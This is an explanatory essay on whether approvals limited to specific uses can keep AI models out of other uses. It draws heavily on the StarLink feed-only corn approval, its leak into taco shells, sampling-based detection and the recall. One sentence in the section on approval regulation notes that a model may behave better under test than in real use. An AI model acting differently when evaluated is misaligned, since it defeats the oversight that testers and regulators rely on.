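# Can approvals limited to specific uses keep AI models out of other uses?

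## What a use-limited approval is and why AI models raise the question

One AI model can draft a business letter, advise a patient about a medicine and find security flaws in a company's software. A regulator may accept the letters, be undecided about the medical advice and oppose letting strangers look for security flaws. Can it permit the letters and keep the model out of the other uses? A use-limited approval is meant to do this. It permits a product to be sold or deployed only for stated uses, and all other uses are forbidden or left unapproved. Governments grant such approvals by law or regulation, and companies write similar limits into their contracts.

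Much of the vocabulary comes from crops. In 1998 US regulators gave StarLink, a genetically engineered corn, a split approval, which allowed it in animal feed but not in human food. Two years later StarLink turned up in taco shells. This was leakage, the movement of a product from its approved use into an unapproved one, by accident or on purpose. A channel is the chain of sellers, handlers and processors between the maker and the final user. Segregation means keeping a restricted product physically or technically apart from unrestricted ones along that chain. If segregation fails, the only remaining safeguard is post-market detection, which means finding unapproved uses through testing, inspection, records or complaints after a product is on sale.

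An AI model also reaches its users through a channel. The developer trains the model. A downstream developer builds its own product, such as a tutoring app, on another company's model, and a deployer, such as a school, puts that product to use. Developers' contracts include a usage policy that states what customers may not do with the model. Many laws, including the EU AI Act, attach duties to a product's intended purpose, which is the use its supplier declares. For a general-purpose model, that declaration covers only a small part of what the model can do.

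### Limits on use, user, place and quantity

A limit on use restricts a product to specified purposes, such as animal feed or drafting letters. A limit on user restricts it to specified people or organisations. A limit on place confines it to a country, a hospital or a secure network, and a limit on quantity caps the number of acres, patients or requests. Real schemes combine these limits, often implicitly.

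A seller can check a customer's identity, location and order size at the time of sale, but not what the customer will later do with the product. The buyer may lie about the purpose or change plans. Regulators and sellers therefore often restrict who can buy a product as a substitute for restricting its use, choosing buyers they trust and hoping those buyers behave.

Anthropic says that two of its models from June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share the same underlying model, and that Fable has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells Fable broadly and limits it mainly by use. It limits Mythos mainly by user, providing it only to partners it has approved.

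### Three ways a limit can hold

A limit on use can work because the product cannot do the forbidden thing, because the seller controls each use, or because the law punishes misuse when it is discovered.

Inability is the most dependable of these, since nobody has to watch the buyer. It is also hard to build into a general model, because finding a flaw to repair it takes largely the same skill as finding one to break in. Developers mostly train the model to refuse and put filters around it. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic's safeguards can block a risky cybersecurity or biology query and pass it to another model. But a model that refuses still has the ability, and later changes can bring it out again. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and the software that others build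 around a model can both alter its behaviour and its risks. They leave open how far newer methods can make a model resist such changes.

A seller can control how a product is used only if the product stays in the seller's hands or comes back to them for each use. For AI, this means the seller runs the model on its own computers and checks what customers ask of it. But the seller can seldom tell from a log why a customer asked. A nurse, a novelist and someone in danger could all ask about a lethal dose in the same words.

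Authorities can let a product circulate freely and rely on punishment to deter buyers from misusing it. Someone tempted to break the rule weighs the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a heavy fine does little if nobody expects to pay it. The threat of punishment deters people least when the authorities cannot identify or reach them, and punishment comes too late when the harm cannot be repaired.

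Sellers combine these methods. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, says the models it resells are restricted by the refusals each developer trains into its model, the developer's usage policy, and AWS's own abuse detection.

### What the developer can see

A seller's control depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on the seller's or a cloud company's computers, and customers reach it over the internet, so the host can log access and cut it off. When a customer buys directly from the developer, the developer is the host. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, and it applies the same rule when other companies sell those models.

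When a cloud company resells a model, the cloud company holds the records. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers many developers' models, AWS runs each model in accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the reseller polices use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that automated systems may look for breaches of AWS's terms or the developers' policies, and that AWS may question a customer and suspend access.

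The depth of this checking varies by model. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS employees do the review, AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days, and none of it goes to Anthropic. Customers whose settings forbid retention get an error instead of an answer, unless they have an exemption. Most models on the service require no human review, and for some, such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no content.

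A developer that cannot read the traffic to its models can still cut off access to them. On June 12, 2026, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke every user's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after the models became available there. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic cited a US export control directive. AWS has since restored Fable 5. Revoking all access through a reseller is a much blunter measure than blocking one forbidden use and allowing the others.

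Customers also object to monitoring, often for good reasons such as confidentiality. Forrester noted that Anthropic's 30-day rule overrode agreements in which some customers had paid for a promise that nobody would keep their data. Anthropic later offered a compromise in which business customers store the records in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's systems monitor them for misuse. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

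Downstream developers put another layer between a model's developer and the people who use it. If a tutoring company builds on a hosted model, thousands of pupils' questions may arrive under a single customer account. If the host keeps the questions, it can read them, but it may know nothing about who is asking or what the app has promised them. AWS's terms make the customer responsible for what its end users type in. If the tutoring app becomes a counselling service, the tutoring company will know long before the model's developer does.

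Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so once they are released the developer can't monitor how people use them or stop misuse by closing an account. It can still publish licence terms and sue if it learns of a breach. AWS treats OpenAI's open-weight models differently even on Bedrock, where it retains suspicious traffic to OpenAI's other models but exempts the open-weight ones. AWS gives no reason, though such checks would achieve little against a user who can run the same file elsewhere.

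### The case for and against

The argument for use-limited approval is that doubts about one use need not hold up the others. A regulator that can only approve or reject a whole product must either block many harmless uses or allow uses that nobody has cleared. Biotechnology offers a precedent. In an interview published by Microsoft Research (2025), the bioethicist Alta Charo said that the field regulates applications of a technology rather than the technology itself, and that it distinguishes hazards from risks. A hazard is something that could cause harm, and the risk depends on how people use it. By that reasoning, a single decision about a whole AI model is too coarse, because the risk varies with the use.

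The argument against use-limited approvals is that they release a product and then rely on controlling how it is used. By granting approval, the regulator gives up its strongest power, which is to withhold permission. Sellers, handlers and customers must then keep the uses apart, and some of them would profit from the forbidden use. If the product does leak, it will be used in a setting for which nobody approved it and perhaps nobody tested it.

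Whether a use-limited approval is worthwhile depends on four quantities: the benefit of the approved use (B), the net harm if the forbidden use went ahead freely (H), the share of that harm that occurs despite the limit (s), and the cost of enforcement (C). A use-limited approval is better than a complete refusal when B is greater than sH + C, and better than unrestricted approval when (1 − s)H is greater than C. Supporters tend to assume that s is small. Critics answer that nobody knows s at the time of approval, and that when H is very large, even a small s leaves too much harm. A limited approval may well be the best option for letters and medical advice, but this is much less clear for a model that can help to attack a power grid.

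### Where approval regulation fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell examine a broader proposal that governments should license frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it goes further, and uses the results to decide whether "part or all" of the next steps may proceed. A use-limited approval allows only part of them.

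Such a regime works for drugs, they argue, because the regulator can identify the product as a particular molecule, knows which firms make it, can see that trials are taking place, and knows roughly what can go wrong. For example, there are established ways to measure liver damage and decades of statistics on it.

AI meets these conditions poorly. Actors all along the channel can modify a model, so it is unclear when a changed model counts as a new product that needs its own approval. Organisations often deploy models they didn't train, and they may lack the expertise and inside information to test them properly. Experts who test a model by trying to provoke bad behaviour tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined, and a model may behave better under test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that regulators could monitor AI closely enough. US agencies employed more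 than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and there is no comparable workforce for AI developers. Even the FDA struggles to get follow-up studies finished after approval. Companies had committed to 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

After a medicine is approved, a licensed profession of prescribers and the threat of lawsuits govern much of its everyday use. Carpenter and Ezell find that similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage. They do see one promising way to detect new models, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice it. But this would not reveal an approved model giving unapproved medical advice, which needs no unusual amount of computing power.

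They say that none of this proves impossibility. American drug regulation developed gradually, starting in 1906 with powers to inspect products and remove them from the market, then adding review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. They also caution that learning gradually is a poor plan if the worst harm arrives early.

### Genetic engineering as a comparison

*Genetically Modified Organisms* (Grotto, 2019) presents engineered organisms as a "precautionary tale" for AI. It describes both as long-awaited technologies that most scientists and policy elites think are safe, though certain applications raise hard ethical questions and some commentators warn that careless or malicious use could cause a planet-wide catastrophe. The parallel suggests that arguments about particular applications can persist even when experts broadly accept the technology. It does not settle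 whether a seller can allow some applications while preventing others.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) looks at laboratory genetics. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 participants met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume under restrictions. Vermeer attributes the agreement to a small community with shared norms and a narrow question about safety. He contrasts this with the gene editing of human embryos, where the ethical disagreements were deeper and more groups had a stake. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos, in breach of Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known and had not stopped him, and he was sentenced to prison only after the children were born. This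 was leakage in the sense used here, because a laboratory technique was carried into a forbidden use.

Vermeer draws two lessons for AI. A voluntary halt is unlikely to hold without agreement about the risks, and controls work better on physical things, such as cell cultures, than on software. His closest precedent for the second lesson is encryption. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption products for about two decades, but motivated users abroad still obtained them, and the weakened export versions left security holes that lasted for years. He advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights (the trained parameters that define a model).

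The crop comparison is also weakest here. Grain mostly leaks by accident, when a truck or storage bin holds two kinds in turn, and the leaked grain disappears as animals and people eat it. Corn can spread through pollen and stray seed, but only at the pace of a growing season. Someone can copy a model file perfectly in minutes, and one leaked copy can serve any number of users for years, so s in the sum above can jump from almost nothing to almost everything. Many of those who misuse a model also do so on purpose, by rephrasing a refused request, opening a new account or retraining the model.

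These differences matter because comparisons shape policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 analogies for AI and describes cases where the choice of analogy materially affected how internet and AI law was handled. The crop analogy can also mislead in the other direction. A farmer cannot track grain or stop its use after selling it, but the host of an AI model can do both for as long as the model stays on the host's computers.

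## StarLink corn: how a feed-only approval failed

StarLink was a yellow corn that produced its own insecticide. Its developer, Plant Genetic Systems, had given it a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) so that it would make Cry9C, a protein that kills the European corn borer and several other pests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates such a protein as a pesticide even though the plant makes it, so the company needed EPA's permission to sell the seed.

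### From all uses to feed only

Plant Genetic Systems initially applied, in April 1997, to register Cry9C for use in corn that both people and animals could eat, according to the chronology in Taylor and Tick's *The StarLink Case* (2001), a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future.

EPA had to apply two laws. Under the pesticide law, it weighs a product's benefits against its risks before granting a registration (a licence to sell). Under the food law, it may allow a pesticide residue in food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". It then sets a maximum amount (a tolerance) or exempts the substance from needing one. Food containing a residue with neither a tolerance nor an exemption counts as adulterated and is illegal to sell, however small the amount of residue.

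EPA could not tell whether Cry9C would cause allergic reactions. People had already had some dietary exposure to the proteins in earlier Bt crops, and those proteins had nothing in common with known allergens. Cry9C's amino acid sequence did not resemble a known allergen's, but the protein withstood heat and simulated stomach digestion, as some allergens do, and an animal study suggested that it might cause allergies. EPA later explained in *Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2007) that no definitive test exists for a protein from a source with no record of causing food allergy, so assessors compare several of its features with those of known allergens and form a judgement. EPA found no other risk to health or the environment, and no risk to people who ate meat from animals fed on StarLink.

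In November 1997 EPA announced that the company now wanted a temporary exemption for feed only. EPA registered StarLink on May 12, 1998, for domestic animal feed and industrial uses such as ethanol, and ten days later it published a permanent feed-only exemption. In *The StarLink Situation*, an Iowa State University analysis from October 2000, Harl, Ginder and colleagues attributed the developers' willingness to accept such a cumbersome approval to a "gold rush" among biotechnology firms, each of which wanted an early place in the market.

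EPA's safety finding depended on the limit working. In May 1998 the agency was reasonably certain that no harm would result because the exemption was "limited to feed use only" (quoted in Van Cleve 2002, *Regulating Environmental and Safety Hazards of Agricultural Biotechnology for a Sustainable World*). In effect, EPA assumed that s, the share of the harm that occurs despite the limit, was zero.

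The developers also treated the limit as temporary. AgrEvo took over the registration in October 1998 and petitioned for food use the next month. The label allowed seed growers to store harvested seed until EPA granted a registration "for full commercial use". A company that expects to sell into every market within a year or two has little reason to pay for a separate grain channel.

### The conditions and who was to enforce them

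Most of the conditions appear in EPA's *Notice of Pesticide Registration* (1998) and the accompanying label. EPA changed some of the conditions in February 1999.

| Condition | What EPA required | Who had to make it work |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Grain only for animal feed, non-food industry or growing more seed | The company, which was liable for its customers' actions; the FDA for food already on sale |
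| Buffer | The same limit on all corn grown within 660 feet of StarLink | The company and its growers, even where the corn was a neighbour's |
| Trade | No StarLink or buffer corn in international commerce | Growers, who were to learn of it from the label |
| Acreage | At most 120,000 acres in 1998, and 2.5 million from February 1999 | The company, with EPA reading its reports |
| Records | A database of sales by state and county, with a yearly report to EPA | The company |
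| Insect refuge | Ordinary corn planted nearby, to slow the evolution of resistant insects | The company, which had to require it of growers |
| Signed agreements | A written promise from each grower to keep to the feed limit | The company, through seed firms and their dealers |
| Expiry | An end date of May 30, 1999, later moved to May 30, 2000 | EPA |

Of all the conditions, the signed grower agreements have the start date that is hardest to establish. Taylor and Tick list them among the terms of May 1998, while Van Cleve attaches them to the later registration, though both rely on the same 2001 EPA fact sheet. Neither the 1998 notice nor the amendment of February 1, 1999 mentions them. In the amendment, EPA (1999) instead told AgrEvo to carry out the company's own plan for directing grain to feed and industrial uses. The agreement form that Harl and colleagues describe is dated April 2000,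 after farmers had already grown StarLink for two seasons. Not every grower was asked to sign it. In October 2000, after the taco shell discovery, the company was still using its website to ask growers to return their signed copies.

On paper, EPA gave nearly all the work to a firm that made money selling the seed. If the firm failed to do it, EPA could cancel the registration. That would stop the next year's sales but not bring back grain that had already left the farm.

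EPA had less power over farmers than over the company that sold the seed. *Post-Market Oversight of Biotech Foods* (Taylor and Tick 2003) found that EPA regarded Bt seed as a "treated article", not as a pesticide, so a farmer who broke the rules answered to the company under a contract, not to EPA. A farmer who had signed nothing might not have answered to anyone, although the StarLink label carried the usual warning that misuse violated federal law. Taylor and Tick also found that EPA spent nothing on ordinary compliance checks for these crops. It relied on the companies' annual reports and on reviews when registrations came up for renewal. The FDA could remove adulterated food from sale, but it had no routine programme for finding engineered crops in food.

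After the leak, EPA blamed the company, which was by then part of Aventis. Johnson said in *Statement by Stephen Johnson EPA Deputy Assistant Administrator for Pesticides* that the company had been responsible for keeping StarLink in animal feed, and "that responsibility clearly was not met". This is a fair reading of the conditions, but EPA had also chosen an arrangement in which no official would learn of a breach on a farm unless the company reported it.

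The arrangement came from chemical pesticides, where it works better. A farmer who sprays a field controls how much of the chemical to apply and is legally bound by the label. Rain and time then remove some of the residue, and the FDA tests food for what is left. With StarLink, the pesticide was inside the kernel and went wherever the kernel went. As Taylor and Tick pointed out in 2001, only the farmer knew for certain what was in the load, but he or she controlled only the first sale.

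### A small crop, widely spread

EPA reported that farmers planted 9,018 acres of StarLink in 1998, 247,694 in 1999 and about 350,000 in 2000. The 2000 planting was only 0.43% of US corn, and StarLink never exceeded 1.5% of the corn in any state. The 2000 crop was nearly three times the size EPA had first allowed, but well within the new cap.

StarLink was a small crop, but by January 2000 farmers could choose among 33 hybrids from 15 seed companies. Iowa had the most StarLink, with about 135,000 acres in 2000. According to Harl and colleagues, sellers seem to have concentrated on parts of the state where farmers fed a lot of livestock. This made sense because much of the grain would be used nearby as feed, which was an approved use, but it helped only if growers kept StarLink apart from their other corn.

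### From the seed bag to the taco shell

The leak began with the seed. In November 2000 Garst, an Iowa company that produced most of the StarLink seed, announced that a hybrid it had produced in 1998 and not sold as StarLink appeared to contain some Cry9C. Farmers who bought that hybrid had no reason to keep their crop out of food. In a statement carried by Just Food, Aventis said that its licences allowed seed firms to use Cry9C only in varieties sold as StarLink, and that it did not know how the protein had got into another one.

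The developer was supposed to tell the seed companies the rules, the seed companies would tell their dealers, and the dealers would tell the farmers who bought StarLink itself. Van Cleve quotes an Associated Press report that compared this to "a game of telephone". Garst's spokesman said the company had informed all 3,500 of its dealers. Many of these were "farmer dealers" (O'Reilly 2001, *The Gene Food Segregation Fantasy*), who were usually farmers themselves. Some dealers passed the rules on, but many growers never heard them.

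A farmer could have read the seed bag and the order form carefully and still not have known that people must not eat the corn. Harl and colleagues reproduce the text that apparently appeared on the bags. It described the insect protection, referred growers to a separate guide and warned in capital letters that the wrong herbicide could destroy the crop, but it did not mention the restriction on human food. On the back of at least one firm's order form, the buyer agreed to use the seed to produce grain "for feeding or processing", and processing would ordinarily include milling for food. A company brochure for the 2000 season did state the restriction clearly.

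According to John Wichtrich, a vice president of Aventis CropScience, some growers did not know of the feed-only limit and others forgot it. Many had planted StarLink on a small part of a larger farm, and "sometimes farmers just harvested it all together", he said. CropChoice reported that one grower, Rosenberger, said he had never received the information. Missouri's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had marketed the seed without telling farmers about the restrictions. In both Wichtrich's account and the lawsuit, some growers sold their corn without the limit in mind, though the two differ on who was at fault.

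In December 1999, researchers working for Aventis surveyed 230 StarLink growers. Two had sold the corn for food or export, and another 12.6% did not know what had happened to it after they sold it. So roughly one grower in seven had sold corn that went, or could have gone, to a forbidden use. The true share may have been higher, because the survey relied on the growers' own accounts. This warning came before farmers planted the largest StarLink crop.

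Pollen carried the gene into the corn of farmers who had never bought the seed. Corn pollinates by wind, so EPA also applied the feed limit to corn within 660 feet of a StarLink field. For a square 40-acre field surrounded by corn, that added about 111 acres, nearly three times the field itself. Some of that land could belong to neighbours who had no contract with the company and no way of recognising the altered kernels. Iowa's attorney general, Tom Miller, said that his office did not believe "most producers were aware of this requirement".

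The next step was the elevator, a depot that buys grain from farmers, stores it and ships it to processors. Elevators deliberately mix many farmers' corn in shared bins and sell it as a uniform commodity, and nothing about a load of StarLink would have made a manager set it aside. In the late summer of 2000, farmers were emptying their stores of 1999 corn to make room for the new harvest, so old StarLink reached elevators before anyone was looking for it. Harl and colleagues cite a grain-trade estimate that 267 elevators may have received some.

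To protect themselves, makers of corn syrup and starch had kept StarLink on a list of unwanted varieties since 1998. In August 1999 several processors asked farmers to identify corn that Europe had not approved, including StarLink, and send it for livestock feed. Many farmers complied, but such a request works only if the person delivering the corn knows which varieties are in the load.

Azteca Milling, whose mill in Plainview, Texas, supplied the taco shell factory, said it bought corn only from farmers under contract to grow varieties on its own list, which included no genetically modified corn. These terms were stricter than most, including EPA's, and Azteca had a commercial reason to enforce them, but StarLink still got into its flour. The contracts could not stop pollen from a neighbour's field or remove Cry9C from seed sold as ordinary. A farmer could also have broken the contract.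 Taylor and Tick's chronology does not establish which of these happened.

A factory in Mexicali, Mexico, made the flour into taco shells, and Kraft sold them in American supermarkets under the Taco Bell brand. In September 2000, a laboratory found StarLink DNA in the shells. By then the corn had crossed a border and entered food, both of which the label prohibited.

### Why a rare crop reached so many lots

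How could less than half a percent of the crop cause trouble across the whole corn trade? Much of the answer is in the arithmetic of mixing. Suppose that one farm in 200 grows a restricted crop and that a lot of grain blends the harvests of 200 farms chosen at random. Each farm has a 0.995 chance of not growing the crop. The lot is clean only if all 200 farms are free of it, and the chance of this is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance that the lot contains some restricted grain is therefore

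1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

These illustrative inputs assume that every restricted farm sends its corn into the common supply and that such farms are scattered evenly. StarLink growers actually clustered in places such as north-western Iowa, so the risk was higher for lots from those places and lower for lots from elsewhere. Even so, the chance in this calculation depends strongly on the number of farms in a lot, rising from about 10% with 20 farms to above 99% with 1,000.

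By the same calculation, if four in five farms growing the restricted corn kept it out of the common supply, a lot combining corn from 200 farms would still have an 18% chance of containing some of it. To lower that chance to 1%, 99 in 100 would have to keep it out.

Mixing also dilutes the restricted corn. If 200 farms of equal size supply a lot, one farm's corn makes up only 0.5% of it, and anyone who eats from the lot gets a much smaller dose than they would from the restricted corn alone. A small enough dose of an allergen may cause no reaction, so blending StarLink with other corn probably reduced the danger to each person who ate it. But Cry9C had no permitted level in food, so each time an elevator blended a load of StarLink, the amount of unlawful grain grew.

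### The end of split approvals

Within days of the discovery, environmental groups, food manufacturers and supporters of biotechnology, who seldom agreed about engineered crops, all called for an end to split approvals. In October 2000 EPA said it was unlikely to grant any more, and on March 7, 2001, it announced that it would grant none for biotech products. A company that wanted to sell an engineered crop for feed would also need approval for food. StarLink had been the only biotech crop that EPA approved for feed and industrial use but not for human food, according to *Anti-borer corn seed still has a few bugs*, a business magazine's account.

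EPA's legal power to do this was less clear. Taylor and Tick asked whether the agency could refuse a feed use that met the safety standard for animals. Regulators ordinarily judge a product for the use its maker requests, and they had often approved products for animals alone. Neither the pesticide law nor the food law expressly allows EPA to refuse a use because the product might later get into human food.

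EPA could argue that two laws supported its policy. The pesticide law requires it to consider risks to people from residues from a pesticide's use, and the food law requires it to count "all anticipated dietary exposures". After StarLink, EPA could hardly say it did not anticipate that feed corn would get into human food. An applicant could reply that such residues come from other people breaking the law, and that the remedy is to enforce the limit rather than refuse a safe product. Taylor and Tick left the question open and asked whether EPA needed to clarify the policy's legal basis.

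They also saw a drawback to a flat ban. A future crop might contain a substance that is valuable in animal feed but undesirable in human food, and its maker could never meet a rule requiring approval for both. They asked how much assurance should justify an exception for such a crop. EPA had required very little in 1998, and its new policy allowed no exceptions.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, drew the opposite lesson in *Biotech After the Recall*. It argued that EPA might have been too strict, because there was no substantive evidence that StarLink harmed anyone and most observers had expected EPA to approve it for food. If EPA had, there would have been no limit to break. But the law required the company to show that StarLink's protein, Cry9C, was safe, and in 1998 it had not. EPA's scientific advisers reviewed further data in 2000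 and 2001 and still saw a "medium likelihood" that Cry9C was a potential allergen.

### Would stricter conditions have worked?

Taylor and Tick asked whether EPA could make approval depend on the company taking more active steps, or on the market having a system that could keep the grain separate. The simplest such step would have been to withhold seed from anyone who had not signed an agreement. This would have cost little and reduced much of the growers' ignorance of the limit, but it would not have secured full compliance. Taylor and Tick found in 2003 that growers of other Bt corn, surveyed anonymously about the 2001 season, reported following the insect refuge rules about 80% of the time, even though they were meant to accept those rules by contract. Growers also had a stake in the refuges, which keep the insecticide working. They gained nothing by keeping StarLink out of food, so compliance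 with the feed limit might well have been worse. In the mixing example, 80% compliance leaves some restricted grain in almost one lot in five.

Requiring a separate channel would have addressed the mixing at grain elevators. Such channels existed, and by 2003 handlers processed as much as 10% of the US corn crop under systems that preserve the identity of each lot. These systems develop where buyers will pay extra for the grain. StarLink, as a feed-only crop, had fewer possible buyers than ordinary corn, so separate bins and trucks would have been a pure cost to whoever provided them. According to the business magazine, the product's revenue was less than $1 million. The company could not have paid for much segregation out of that, and it would probably have withdrawn the seed if EPA had insisted.

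EPA could also have required a test for Cry9C before approving the crop. It normally requires a method for measuring a pesticide when it sets a maximum residue, but it had exempted Cry9C from a maximum in feed, so it did not require a method. The FDA therefore had no test ready when the first reports appeared. A cheap test at the elevator would have caught some StarLink loads before they were mixed with other corn, and growers would have known that their loads might be checked.

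The condition most likely to have worked was a limit on who could buy the seed. The April 2000 agreement let growers sell their grain to feed mills, neighbours with livestock and elevators that supplied feeders. EPA could instead have allowed seed sales only to livestock farmers who would feed the whole crop to their own animals. Growers would then have had no lawful reason to take StarLink to an elevator, and an inspector could have compared the seed a farmer bought with the size of the herd. The rule would have shrunk an already small market, and it would not have stopped pollen from reaching neighbouring fields or Cry9C from turning up in seed that nobody had sold as StarLink.

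## StarLink corn: how the leak was detected and removed

Advocacy groups found StarLink in food at a time when no official was looking for it there. In July 2000 Genetically Engineered Food Alert, a coalition of environmental and food safety groups, began a campaign to get engineered ingredients off American grocery shelves until companies had fully tested and labelled them. The coalition paid a private laboratory, Genetic ID, to test corn products, and the laboratory found StarLink DNA in Taco Bell taco shells from a grocery store in the Washington, D.C., area. The Washington Post published the result on September 18. Some government officials doubted the testing, according to Taylor and Tick's chronology, but further tests confirmed the result, and Kraft recalled the shells nationwide four days after the article appeared.

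The EPA had never required a test for Cry9C, so the FDA had to develop one, with help from Aventis, before it could check the finding. On October 26, more than five weeks after the article, the FDA told its field offices to collect and test foods made from yellow corn as a top priority.

A government document, reported in the press in September 2001, indicated that Aventis and the US government had some sign of StarLink in food more than half a year before the campaigners found it. The sign was the December 1999 grower survey, in which a few farmers admitted selling the corn for food or export. Neither Aventis nor the government followed up by testing food. The campaigners had a motive to look and didn't need permission, because anyone can buy taco shells and send them to a laboratory. Outsiders have no such access to a customer's private exchanges with an AI model.

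### Testing for DNA and testing for protein

A laboratory can test for StarLink's altered gene or for the Cry9C protein that the gene produces. The gene test copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. It was the most sensitive method available, and the FDA used it on food from shops, but it was too slow and complicated for a mill with trucks waiting. A positive result showed that StarLink had gone into the food, but not how much Cry9C was left.

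Mills used a protein test strip instead. *Testing for StarLink Corn* (2002), the US Department of Agriculture's instructions to grain inspectors, describes the procedure. The inspector grinds 800 kernels in a blender, shakes the powder with water, lets it settle and stands a strip in a little of the liquid for five or ten minutes. One red line means the strip is working, and a second below it means antibodies on the strip have reacted to Cry9C.

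The strip gives only a positive or negative result, and it works reliably only down to about one StarLink kernel in 800. According to EPA, a StarLink kernel contained roughly 13,000 parts per billion of Cry9C, and the strip's detection limit was about 20. Grinding one StarLink kernel with 799 ordinary ones dilutes the protein to about 16 parts per billion, close to that limit. One StarLink kernel in a batch of 2,400 would leave only about 5 parts per billion, which the strip would probably miss. To test 2,400 kernels, an inspector must therefore divide them into three batches of 800 and use a strip for each.

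### How many kernels to test

FDA (2001) recommended that mills test at least 2,400 kernels from every truck, rail car or barge of yellow corn. If any of the three test strips was positive, the mill was to send the whole lot to animal feed or industrial use. The advice covered dry mills, which make flour and meal, and producers of masa, the dough used for tortillas. It did not cover wet mills, which make syrup, oil and starch, because wet milling removes nearly all the protein.

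The figure of 2,400 comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a fraction p of the kernels in a lot are StarLink. A kernel drawn at random is ordinary with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n kernels are all ordinary, and that the lot passes by mistake, is (1 − p)^n. To catch a lot containing 0.19% StarLink 99% of the time, the inspector needs this chance to be 1%:

(1 − 0.0019)^n = 0.01

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 0.0019) ≈ 2,421.

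The FDA's sample of 2,400 kernels is close to this and gives a 1.04% chance of missing such a lot. The size of the lot hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Testing under 700 grams of corn could therefore determine what happened to a whole barge.

The rule works much less well for weaker contamination, as these figures from the FDA's guidance show.

| StarLink in the lot | Chance of missing it with 800 kernels | With 2,400 kernels | With 4,800 kernels |
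|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
| 0.19% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 44.9% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.05% | 67.0% | 30.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 92.3% | 78.7% | 61.9% |

StarLink became harder to detect as it was mixed with other corn, so it mattered when the grain was tested. EPA cited an estimate that grain is diluted three to five times at a single point such as an elevator, and it counted at least seven or eight such points between the field and the final user. If a load of pure StarLink is diluted fivefold four times, the result is 0.16% StarLink, and a 2,400-kernel test misses it only about 2% of the time. After one more fivefold dilution, the test misses it about 46% of the time, and the StarLink is in five times as much corn. The FDA therefore wanted testing done as early as possible, at the mill rather than on finished food, although testing at the farm gate would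 have been earlier still.

The calculation also assumes that the StarLink kernels are scattered at random and that the sample represents the lot. But one farmer's load may sit together at one end of a rail car, so inspectors take corn from many places in the car and mix it before they count out the kernels. The choice of sample can matter far more than the quality of the laboratory work. In *Evaluation of sampling plans to detect Cry9C protein in corn flour*, sampling accounted for 92.6% of the variation in test results for cornmeal. The same calculation applies to anyone who checks a small sample for a rare event, including a company that spot-checks how customers use its AI model.

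### Recalls and the buy-back

Kraft's recall was the first of many. ConAgra recalled 12 cornmeal products in early October 2000. Mission Foods, which made Safeway's own-brand shells, recalled everything it had made from yellow corn and switched to white. Azteca stopped producing yellow flour, which had been 15% to 20% of its output, and Kellogg shut a plant in Michigan because it could not guarantee that its corn was free of StarLink. CTAHR, the University of Hawaii's college of tropical agriculture, put the number of recalled products in the hundreds. In July 2001, the FDA found StarLink DNA even in tortilla chips made from white corn.

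Some buyers refused StarLink even for legal uses. Tyson Foods said it would not feed the corn to its chickens, although EPA had approved that use. Such refusals made the clean-up harder, because every lot that a mill turned away needed a lawful buyer.

On September 26, Aventis told seed distributors to stop selling StarLink, and on October 12 it asked EPA to cancel the registration. Between those dates, it agreed with USDA to buy up the corn. A federal agency, the Commodity Credit Corporation, would pay growers the local price on October 2 plus 25 cents a bushel for StarLink and for the corn grown as a buffer around it. Aventis would repay the government for buying, storing, inspecting and moving the corn. Unlike the original feed-only limit, the premium gave farmers a reason to come forward, because even those who had ignored the limit or never heard of it could earn more by declaring the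 corn than by hiding it.

Most of the 2000 harvest could still be kept out of food. John Wichtrich of Aventis estimated in mid-October that 88% of the StarLink was in storage on farms or had gone to feed, but that 9 million bushels had already left the farms. By October 27, officials said they had traced all but 1.2 million bushels (1.5%) of an 80-million-bushel crop. An earlier industry estimate had put the crop to be bought at 45 million bushels, so the larger total probably included buffer corn. These figures cover only the 2000 harvest, and corn from 1999 was already in elevators and in food.

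The buy-back could not recover grain that had already been exported. In late October a Japanese consumers' group found StarLink in snacks and animal feed, though Japan had not approved it for either use. In November South Korea recalled 32,000 pounds of tortillas. The United States agreed with Japan to test export cargoes.

Contaminated seed could have started the problem again the following spring. By April 2001, at least 78 American seed companies had found some Cry9C in their seed corn. USDA had announced in March that it would spend $15 million to $20 million buying the contaminated seed from small companies so that nobody would plant it.

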